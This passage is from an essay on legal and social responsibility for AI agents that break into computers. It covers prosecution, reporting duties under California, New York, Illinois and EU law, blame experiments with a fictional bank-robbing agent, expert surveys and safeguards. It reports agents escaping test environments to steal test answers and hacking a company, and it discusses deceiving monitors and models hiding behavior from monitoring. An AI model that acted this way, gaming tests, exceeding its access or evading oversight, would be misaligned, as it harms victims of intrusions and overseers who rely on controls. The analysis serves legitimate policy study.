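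A company's knowledge could still change the case. US courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Suppose a developer's agents had escaped twice, its engineers expected a third escape, and a manager told them not to look at the logs. A prosecutor would have a much better argument than if the third escape had been unexpected, but would still have to persuade a court that the company's knowledge was enough to meet a law's requirement that it acted "intentionally".

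### Officials and former prosecutors disagree

The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by September 24, when the Associated Press published *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). FBI director Kash Patel had told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to go after people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it couldn't punish people who built something lawfully if a criminal then changed and spread it.

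Both of Patel's examples involve a human criminal, and he did not address a lawful model that breaks into a company during its own developer's test. He was also discussing how to use the FBI's resources, so his answer suggests what the bureau will prioritize, not what the law allows. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly, saying that the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". An executive order that cites the hacking act directs prosecutors to pursue people who *use* AI to enter computers illegally, which is again misuse.

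Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escaped and caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to charge its developer as a warning to others. The hacking act would be hard to use because reckless testing does not prove an intentional break-in. Prosecutors would need another statute, or evidence that someone at the company expected more than the company has admitted.

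Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, saw no indication that the companies had directed their agents to enter another network. He told the AP that an agent "may intentionally be doing something", but that this intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". The agency framing helps a company defend itself here, because any intention would belong to the agent, which prosecutors cannot charge.

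Law professor Ryan Calo also told AFP that a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. He said the company would have to be "at least reckless", by which he meant substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That standard is closer to oblique intent than to ordinary recklessness. A developer that had seen a few earlier escapes might be reckless in the ordinary sense without being substantially certain of another.

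Raj has the better reading of the hacking act as Congress wrote it. But all these lawyers were making predictions, and their facts came largely from the companies' own accounts. Internal messages showing that staff expected a break-in would considerably weaken Raj's argument.

### What three states count as an incident

Reporting laws have the more modest purpose of informing the government that something happened. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require the developer of a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report, but place no such duty on deployers or users.

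The legislative findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, warn of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control. Bengio and colleagues divide the subject in nearly the same way. But the definition that binds companies lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" without using either term. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same list.

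| What happened | Harm needed before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or copied out the model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| A catastrophic risk came true | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |

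For the last of these, the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model did at least one of three things:

- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
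- evaded the control of its developer or user.

One injury is enough to trigger the rule if it results from tampering with the weights or from loss of control. News reports often simplify it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, mentions only the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and the deception clause.

The clauses on weights and weapons mostly describe misuse, while those on deception and evading control are closer to the agency framing. The clause on unsupervised crime doesn't depend on who thought of the crime, so it would treat Brown's vague request and his explicit order alike, as long as he left the agent unsupervised. Zonda's loss of a few million dollars is far too small to count, but a theft of $2 billion would qualify whether the request was vague or explicit.

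Oddly, whether a developer must report an attack can depend on whether a person supervised it. Suppose a hacker uses a model to do $2 billion of damage, approving every step himself, and the attack involves none of the listed kinds of weapon. Unless he also got the model to evade its developer's control, the developer probably has nothing to report. If he instead lets the agent finish unsupervised, the same damage becomes a critical safety incident.

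None of the three laws defines "loss of control". The term might cover a simple software fault if it means only that the model did something its developer could not stop in time, but it covers much less if the model must resist correction. A company whose malfunctioning agent injured one person would have good reason to argue for the narrower meaning.

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer could also argue that a disaster nobody foresaw does not count, even if it hurt many people. I doubt this would persuade many judges, because the legislatures foresaw these kinds of disaster and listed them in the laws.

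California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer has to explain in the report why the event qualifies, but doesn't have to say who was responsible. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. "Factor" might include the AI acting on its own, which AB 316 bars as a defense in California.

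### Why the 2026 break-ins probably did not qualify

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's emergency services office, said at a state hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The wording of SB 53 supports him on three of the four kinds of incident. There are no reports of injuries, which rules out the clauses on weights and loss of control. The damage also seems to have been far below the $1 billion threshold. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which would be only a tenth of that threshold even if it were the full cost of the attack.

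The deception clause is a harder case because it requires no injury or damage. The Institute for Law & AI thought the breach might have met one or more parts of the clause, but found it much less clear that it met them all. The agents left their test environment to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Cheating on a test might deceive the developer about how capable a model is, but the clause requires deception meant to subvert "controls or monitoring", and escaping a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

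The law also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so this exclusion might not apply. Even then, someone would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same questions apply to the break-ins that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed. New York and Illinois had no reporting duty in force at the time.

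Because SB 53 didn't apply, other officials had to use laws written for different problems. Newsroom America reports that California, Alabama, Montana and a coalition of 15 other states demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection laws. These laws let investigators ask whether a company misled its customers, but are less useful for finding out how an agent got past a security control.

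SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made an agent's independence a reason to report. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured, including through a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The attack on Hugging Face would have been a strong candidate for reporting. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes SB 53 as a pared-down version of SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have accepted it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

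In August, OpenAI said that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before its own models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Europe's reporting duty and its exemption for research

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

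- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "malfunctioning" has little effect here, because "incident" can also cover harm from a working system. The definition also sets no minimum in euros for property damage, so a break-in far below California's threshold might count as serious in Europe.

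CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that reporting deadlines under the EU's code of practice depend on severity. The code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two days for an initial report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies whether a thief copies out the model's weights or the model does so itself.

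It is less certain whether the duty covers a model under test. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the act therefore doesn't cover the companies' tests. On this argument, whether the duty applies depends on what the developer was doing at the time, not on how much damage an agent did or whether it acted independently.

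The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that an agent attacking a real company is operating in those conditions. But the act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, which doesn't describe an accidental escape very well. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer better support, because they count a model's life from the start of its main training run. This suggests some duties can begin before release. The exclusion would also be harder to use for a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it.

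These arguments may soon matter. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. New York and Illinois can each seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

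### Which description would a company prefer?

The companies have described the 2026 break-ins as unintended results of testing, and the AP reports that OpenAI called its models' behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented". These descriptions may be true, but they also suit a company that wants to avoid prosecution. Other rules, however, give such a company different incentives.

| Rule | Description that helps the company | Description that hurts it |
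|---|---|---|
| US hacking act | The agent chose the break-in and nobody expected it | Staff ordered the break-in |
| State laws, if one person is injured | A user gave the order and the agent obeyed | The developer lost control |
| State laws on deception | A badly configured test let the agent out | The agent tricked its monitors |
| EU AI Act | The model was still under test | The model was already on the market |

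A company therefore has a reason to emphasize the agent's independence to a prosecutor and play it down to a state reporting office. Doing both would be risky, because California's attorney general and emergency services office may pass incident reports to the federal government, and a prosecutor could then compare the two accounts. If a company had to choose, it would probably admit to losing control and accept the duty to report, since a confidential report is much less damaging than a conviction.

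Blaming a user was not an option in the 2026 tests, which had no outside user.

### Do thresholds avoid the problem?

Under the state laws, whether an event is reportable depends on both the number of injuries and how the harm came about. One injury is reportable if the developer lost control of the model, but not if the model caused the injury by following a user's instructions. Officials therefore have to classify the event before they know which threshold applies. Counting injuries is easier than deciding what an agent intended, and two officials with the same hospital records should usually reach the same number.

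Thresholds also make reporting depend on luck. Suppose the same fault lets an agent into a hobbyist's website in March and a hospital's network in April, where it injures a patient by delaying treatment. Only the April incident could be reportable as a loss of control, although a report in March might have prevented it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

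Some duties in the state laws apply before anything goes wrong. Large developers in California must send the emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer has these duties whether it expects misuse, malfunction or independent action, but it has considerable freedom over what its framework says.

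Another option is to require reports of specific events. US aviation rules require operators to notify investigators immediately of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. A similar rule for AI might require a report whenever a model under test enters a computer that its developer has no permission to use. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive, defective or out of control. It would also produce many more reports, including trivial ones, and the state would need staff who could identify the important ones.

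## Experiments and surveys on whom people hold responsible

Many of these laws leave room for judgment. A juror may have to decide what a developer could have foreseen, and an official may have to decide whether the developer lost control of its system. Psychologists have studied such judgments by giving people short stories about harmful AI systems and asking who was responsible.

Experimenters can change what happens in a story or only how they describe it. In the second kind of experiment, one version might say "the agent emptied the accounts" and another "Brown used an agent to empty the accounts", with the same events in both. Only this kind can show that a description by itself changes whom people hold responsible, but the most detailed evidence on AI agents comes from studies that change the events.

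### When the AI chooses the crime

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies of the Zonda robbery with British and American participants from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each participant read one version of the story and rated every party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. Participants also estimated, for each party, how likely the losses would have been without it. Each party had its own scale, so a participant could give both Brown and the AI a 90.

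In Study 1, 50 people read the version with the vague request. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and rated Brown 42 and 45. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26% referred to intention or foreseeability, 20% to the AI's autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

Study 2 compared three versions, with about 160 people in total.

| Version | Brown: cause | AI: cause | Brown: blame | AI: blame |
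|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the break-in | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses the break-in | 50.9 | 79.5 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses the goal as well | 48 | 78.1 | 49 | 73 |

Brown is blamed 37 points less when he doesn't order the crime. Most people would expect this large effect, because he has done something much less bad.

In the last row, Brown asks for nothing and only mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, yet participants blamed him as much as when he told the AI to make money quickly. Carro and Lagnado had expected the ratings to change gradually as the AI made more of the decisions, but they found no significant difference between the last two versions. People seem to care much more about whether a human chose the crime than about whether the AI chose only the method or the goal too. An average of 49 is hard to interpret. Some participants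 may have thought Brown was half to blame, while others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. Individual ratings also varied widely.

Some labels also changed between the stories, along with the facts. The text calls Brown "a malicious user" when he orders the break-in and "a user" otherwise. In the version with the vague request, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". The study can't show how much of the 37-point difference comes from these words. Probably little does, since readers would see someone who orders a bank robbery as malicious without the label.

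### The same acts by a human and by an AI

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Together, Studies 2 and 3 show how much blame the AI and Brown each received for the same act.

| What the party did | Blame if it was Brown | Blame if it was the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the break-in | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to break in | 87 | 47 |
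| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose the break-in and carried it out | 94 | 74 |

Brown gets more blame in every row, and the difference is largest when one party obeys the other. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people expect a human to be able to refuse, while an AI that follows an order seems more like a tool. If jurors think this way too, Zonda's lawyers may struggle to persuade them that an agent resembles an employee.

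Other studies have found mixed results on whether people blame humans more than machines. Carro and Lagnado cite a study by Stuart and Kneer in which a robot received less blame than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision. They also cite Malle and colleagues, who found that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In healthcare, Qiao and colleagues found roughly equal ratings. The result may depend on what people expect a machine to do in each setting, so the ratings for a bank robbery may not apply to a medical error or a car crash.

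### Adding a careless developer

Study 4 was the first to include the company that built the AI in the story. About 80 people read each of two versions. In one, Brown orders the break-in, and the company has released the system despite knowing from its own tests that it could help attack banks. In the other, Brown makes his vague request, and the company has not done enough security testing.

| Version and question | Brown | AI | Developer |
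|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit order: cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Explicit order: blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Explicit order: foreseeability | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| Vague request: cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Vague request: blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Vague request: foreseeability | 25 | 61 | 62 |

Participants gave the developer about 80 for blame in both versions, with no statistically significant difference, so they evidently did not think that Brown's crime excused the company. In the version where Brown ordered the theft, they thought the developer could foresee the losses better than he could. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a developer to know more about what its system can do, while a criminal may not know whether his instruction will work.

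The two versions differ in what both Brown and the developer did. Releasing a system after a worrying test seems more reckless than failing to test it properly, so participants might have blamed the developer more for that. But they might also have blamed it less because a criminal had given the order, and the two effects could have canceled out. To find out, Carro and Lagnado would need to test the other two combinations: a criminal order with too little testing, and a vague request with ignored test results. The developer broke a norm in both versions, so adding one with a careful developer would also help show whether people would blame a company that did everything right.

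Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding the developer reduced Brown's responsibility but not the AI's. This applies only to the vague request, where Brown's blame fell from 50 in Study 2, without the developer, to 36 in Study 4, with the developer. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, but only Brown's decrease was statistically significant. When Brown ordered the crime, his blame was 87 without the developer and 88 with the developer.

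There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, Carro and Lagnado directly tested whether the two decreases differ and found no significant difference for causality, blame or foreseeability. The fact that only one decrease was significant doesn't show that they differ. Second, the stories differ in more than the developer. Study 2 mentions Brown's political campaign, but Study 4 leaves it out and adds that he went grocery shopping while the AI was running. Study 1 is a better comparison for Study 4 because it also leaves out the campaign. Brown's blame rating in Study 1 was 45, so the decrease is about 9 points instead of 13, and his causal rating decreases by only 4. With groups this small and ratings this varied, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

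The shopping trip is a small test of Elish's idea that operators take the blame when a system fails. The developer in the story says it expects users to supervise the AI continuously, and that supervision might have caught the theft in time. Participants still blamed the developer far more than Brown. They may have discounted its excuse because the company had failed to do its own tests. Elish's operators were also trained professionals whose job was to watch a machine, and people probably expect more of them than of someone using an AI assistant.

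In Study 2, participants who read that Brown had ordered the break-in rated the likelihood of the losses occurring without him at about 24 out of 100. In Study 4 the figure was 59. Perhaps the Study 4 participants thought that if a company releases a dangerous system to millions of people, somebody else will eventually give it the same order. If so, punishing Brown would seem to them a poor way to prevent the next robbery, however much he deserved it. But the study did not include a question about what to do about the system.

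### Describing the AI as two parts

Study 5 left out the developer and told participants that the AI had two parts: a large language model that interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When Brown ordered the break-in, this made little difference. Participants rated his blame at 93, the model's at 48 and the tool's at 50.

With the vague request, the blame rating was 79 for the tool, 70 for the model and 28 for Brown. Brown's rating was 17 points lower than in Study 1, although he had done exactly the same thing, and the difference is too large to dismiss easily as chance. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many candidates a story offers, even though they rate each one on a separate scale and so don't have to.

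Of the five studies, this comes closest to changing only the description of the event, since many real agents consist of a language model connected to tools. It suggests that a technical account of an accident could make the user look less responsible simply because it names more parts of the machine. Study 1 used different participants, so a fair test would have to randomly assign people to the two descriptions within a single study.

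Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI reduced its own causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7. They say that they averaged the ratings of its two parts, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The other part, the tool, was rated 78.4, almost as high as the undivided AI, and the average of the two is 73.5. So it is unclear whether splitting the system reduces its share of responsibility at all.

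The difference between the model and the tool could matter if separate companies supplied them. Participants blamed the part that carried out the theft more than the part that planned it, so a deployer that had connected another company's model to its own payment software might get more of the blame. The story mentioned no companies, though, and people might judge two firms differently from two pieces of software.

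Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. The results show that people readily blame humans for what an autonomous AI does. Matthias's question, however, was whether such blame is fair, which cannot be determined from how highly people rate it.

### Changing only the words

The best-supported effect of wording on blame comes from a study of an accident that didn't involve AI. Fausey and Boroditsky told people about a Mrs. Smith who reached for a napkin and set a tablecloth on fire. People who read that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than people who read that "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025) describe this result in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* and note that other researchers have replicated it.

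Their own experiment tested whether similar changes of grammar affect how people judge an AI and its maker. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished the study and remembered the story. The story was about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from a company called Health A.I., whose advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated how responsible each party was on a scale from 1 to 100.

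| Party | Mean rating, agent wording | Mean rating, instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording hardly changed the average ratings. Petersen and Almor conclude that describing the AI as an agent made students hold the company less responsible, but the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording.

Their conclusion comes from a statistical model that also takes into account how much experience each student had with AI. It includes an interaction term, which allows the effect of the wording to depend on experience. Put simply,

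effect of the wording = a + b × experience.

Petersen and Almor report *a* as the "main effect" of the wording, but unless researchers first adjust the experience scale, *a* is the effect only for someone whose experience score is zero. They mention no such adjustment. Suppose the agent wording lowered the company's rating by 10 points among novices and raised it by 10 among an equal number of experienced students. The model could produce a significant *a* even though the company's average rating had not changed.

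The direction of the effect is also doubtful. In the models for both the AI and the company, the coefficient for the wording is negative and the interaction is positive. Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent wording made the AI seem more responsible to less experienced students. If they coded the two wordings the same way in both models, the agent wording should also have made the company seem more responsible to the least experienced students, which is the opposite of what they report. That reading would fit the averages better, but checking it would require their data and code.

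The study was also too small to detect a modest effect on the company's ratings. Given how much the ratings varied, researchers would need around 900 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and this study had 57 and 65. Petersen and Almor did not calculate a sample size in advance. They checked afterwards that the effect size had stabilized, but only for the ratings of the AI. Their data are compatible with the agent wording lowering the company's average rating by about 5 points, raising it by about 11, or having no effect. So the experiment is weak evidence that companies can avoid responsibility by describing their products as agents, but it doesn't rule that out.

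According to Carro and Lagnado, Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) found that people who perceive more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. Describing an AI as an agent might shift blame in the same way if it leads people to see more of a mind in the AI, but this finding alone doesn't show that it does.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues studied an AI-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for more than $400,000. They varied whether they described the AI as a tool or an agent. Describing it as an agent reduced the responsibility people assigned to the artist and increased the responsibility they assigned to the technologist who had developed the system. If people judged Brown's robbery the same way, the agency framing would shift responsibility from the user to the developer, contrary to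 the worry that talk of autonomous agents protects AI companies. But people may think about credit for a painting quite differently from blame for a theft.

### Whom experts expect to address each risk

Most of these experiments concern an event that has already happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on who should address AI risks over the following five years. The project was led from MIT and the University of Queensland, and the survey ran between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

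The survey covered the 24 subjects in Slattery and colleagues' repository and seven kinds of party. Experts rated the parties from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), but only for risks the experts knew about. The median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. "Governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) also got 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, and users got no more than a moderate rating, although experts considered both groups highly vulnerable.

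The risk of AI pursuing its own goals, which is close to the agency framing, belongs to the survey's system safety group. The risk of cyberattacks and weapons, a clear case of misuse, belongs to the malicious use group. Experts were particularly likely to agree on the high rating for developers in these two groups. Saeri and colleagues define agreement mainly as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median. Their explanation is that in both cases the model itself makes the harm possible, so anything a deployer or user does may come too late or be too small to prevent the worst outcomes.

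Individual experts gave more varied answers about the other parties. For cyberattacks and weapons, one rated them as follows:

| Party | Responsibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Primary | They control access keys, networks and the response to incidents |
| Developers of specialized AI | Primary, if their systems enable cyber operations, robotics, or biological or chemical work | They supply the dangerous tools |
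| General-purpose developers and infrastructure providers | High | They can secure their systems and supply chains |
| Governance actors | High | They set and enforce mandatory controls |
| Users | Minimal | They control neither the system's design nor its repair |
| Affected public | None | No separate reason given |

For AI pursuing its own goals, another expert listed governance actors among those mainly responsible, because only they can efficiently defuse races between developers and between countries. A government official and a company engineer might therefore both have a lot to do about either misuse or misalignment, but their work would differ.

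An expert could give users a rating as low as 1 for cyberattacks and still think that a user who carries one out should be punished. The survey had no separate category for criminals. It defined a user as anyone who uses or relies on an AI system without significantly modifying it, so Brown the bank robber would be in the same group as someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. The survey also asked about responsibility for *addressing* the risk, and people don't expect criminals to lead the work of preventing crime.

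Some experts objected to putting so much responsibility on developers. One, commenting on discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that if we hold manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crimes, manufacturers will make blunt knives and determined criminals will switch to clubs. Another thought that deployers, not model developers, should be responsible for security vulnerabilities because no system can be expected to secure itself. These objections are about specific risks, but they would apply to Brown's agent too. The developer might be able to prevent the robbery only by making the agent less useful to honest customers, or the deployer might be better placed to limit the agent's access to accounts.

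### Three kinds of responsibility in one number

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- **Obligation:** how far a party should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- **Capability:** how far it has the skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Causal influence is close to causal responsibility, while obligation and capability are closer to remedial responsibility. Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating covering all three, as they acknowledge. One expert could give a developer a 5 because they think its recklessness is the main cause of the risk, and might want to fine it. Another could also give it a 5, but because they think it is the only party able to retrain the model, and might want to give it a grant because they consider it blameless.

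Experts can also give different ratings while agreeing about what everyone should do. One rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a government is responsible for AI risks only in the way a judge is responsible for crime, because its job is to hold others responsible. Another wrote that governments had "extreme responsibility" because they have to protect the public. Both experts might support the same law against AI fraud.

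The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, calls its main finding "A responsibility gap", meaning a mismatch between the people most exposed to the risks and those most responsible for addressing them. This is almost the reverse of Matthias's gap, because the experts had no difficulty naming responsible parties. Saeri and colleagues worry that those parties will not act without regulation, liability or some other pressure, because the harm falls mostly on others and precautions could put a company behind its competitors.

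The high ratings for developers also come mostly from people who would not have to do the work. Of the experts who gave their type of employer, about 69% worked at universities or other research organizations and 4% (nine people) worked at frontier AI companies. Academics may well judge this more fairly than the companies would, but developers, if surveyed, could assign more of the responsibility to deployers and users.

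### What the ratings leave open

Carro and Lagnado hope their results will help design liability rules, partly because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. A jury might share their participants' intuition that a criminal user does not excuse a careless developer. But jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case before deciding. A judge may also dismiss the claim before a jury hears it, for example because the law doesn't cover purely financial losses.

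The experiments also let participants blame the AI, an answer that a court can't use. Participants who gave the AI 74 for blame did not have to say who should pay in its place. Some might have held the developer liable for everything its system did, while others might have thought the bank should bear the loss because no human was sufficiently at fault. Carro and Lagnado could find out by asking who should compensate Zonda, since the AI has no money. They could also ask who should make sure such a loss doesn't happen again, because people might give a different answer.

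Expert ratings are also a limited guide to regulation. A regulator may agree that developers are primarily responsible but lack the legal power to inspect them. Only 12 people in Saeri and colleagues' survey worked in government, and they gave their judgments about risks, not about what their agencies would do. We therefore can't use the ratings to predict which official would investigate a robbery like Brown's, or whether calling it misalignment would send the case to a different office.

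The ratings also do not show how to divide a budget, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions work, what they cost or how difficult each risk is to reduce. A company could accept a rating of 5 for both misuse and misalignment and still spend ten times as much on filtering criminal requests as on finding out why its agents commit crimes without being asked to.

Sorting risks into categories did have one practical effect in the survey. It determined which experts were asked about each risk, because they rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals, and 84 in cyberattacks and weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed something similar in 2019: people worried about misuse and people worried about accidents went to different fields for advice. Moving Brown's robbery from one category to the other would change which experts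 judged it, even if both groups gave the developer the same rating.

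## The safeguards and research that each category leads to

Experts may hold a developer equally responsible for misuse and misalignment, but its engineers can't prevent both in the same way. To prevent misuse, they can try to keep criminals from accessing the model or train it to refuse harmful requests. Neither measure helps much when the model does something harmful that an honest customer didn't ask for.

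Shah and colleagues based DeepMind's four risk areas on differences like this one, so their paper is a good guide to which safeguards go with which category. But the paper is a research plan, which the company may not carry out. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are better evidence of what the companies have agreed to do.

### Keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals

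For misuse, the DeepMind plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Work out who could do severe harm with a model, and how.
2. Test whether the model has the abilities they would need.
3. If it doesn't, argue that no special safeguards are necessary.
4. If it does, add safeguards and have a "red team" try to get past them.

Shah and colleagues would give the red team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real criminal may try much harder than a company's testers. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

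Most of these safeguards limit what a person can do with the model. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing the dangerous ability would be better, but Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this was still technically hard to achieve and might damage legitimate uses. Filters check requests and answers for signs of abuse, identity checks restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted customers, and the developer can ban accounts that are repeatedly flagged. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can undo the refusal training and run the model without filters.

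Only the developer can train the original model and guard its weights. Whoever runs the customer accounts, often a deployer, can operate the other safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in a report that filters and user monitoring may also be relevant to companies that build on someone else's model. A deployer that sells an agent to accountants may be better than the developer at noticing a customer who isn't an accountant. Shah and colleagues also suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, which would give organizations like Zonda some of the work.

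### Training the model and limiting what it can do

To deal with misalignment, engineers have to change the model or contain it. Training is difficult because a model learns to produce whatever its trainers reward, and they may reward an answer that only looks right. Shah and colleagues' main remedy is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge well alone. Those judgments then provide a better training signal. Researchers also run alignment tests, which give the model opportunities to misbehave, and use interpretability methods to study how it works inside.

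In case the training fails, engineers treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use the monitor's alarms to train the model, it may learn to hide the bad behavior instead of stopping it.

The developer trains the agent, but a deployer can decide which accounts and tools it may use, and can stop it when an alarm sounds. A user can approve or reject the agent's steps, though Elish's case studies of pilots and plant operators suggest that this may not give the user much control.

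For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering. Developers and deployers can test the system, release it in stages, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes and check its actions before they take effect. Developers can also make the AI more capable, but this is dangerous if they have misjudged the problem. A more capable agent would be less likely to confuse Zonda's accounts with Brown's own, but it would also be better at deliberately breaking into Zonda's. A company that treats misalignment as a mistake might also rely on tests that a deceptive model can pass.

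The table applies these safeguards to three versions of the bank case. The entries are judgments about a fictional robbery, not test results.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | Brown orders the break-in | Brown asks for quick money | The agent confuses the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Helps | Helps if the model also rejects crimes it thinks of itself | No help |
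| Filter on requests | Developer or deployer | Helps | Little help, because the request looks innocent | No help |
| Identity checks and bans | Whoever runs the accounts | Help | Little help | No help |
| Better training signals | Developer | Some help | Help | Little help |
| Monitoring of the agent's actions | Developer or deployer | Helps | Helps | May help |
| User approval of each transfer | Deployer sets it up, user approves | No help, because Brown wants the money | Helps if Brown reads carefully | Helps if Brown reads carefully |
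| Limits on the agent's tools | Deployer | Help | Help | Help |

An engineer who knew only that an agent had robbed a bank might therefore choose the wrong safeguard. Even excellent identity checks might not stop the agent after Brown's vague request. But limits on the agent's tools help in all three versions, so a deployer can start with those before anyone knows what kind of failure it was.

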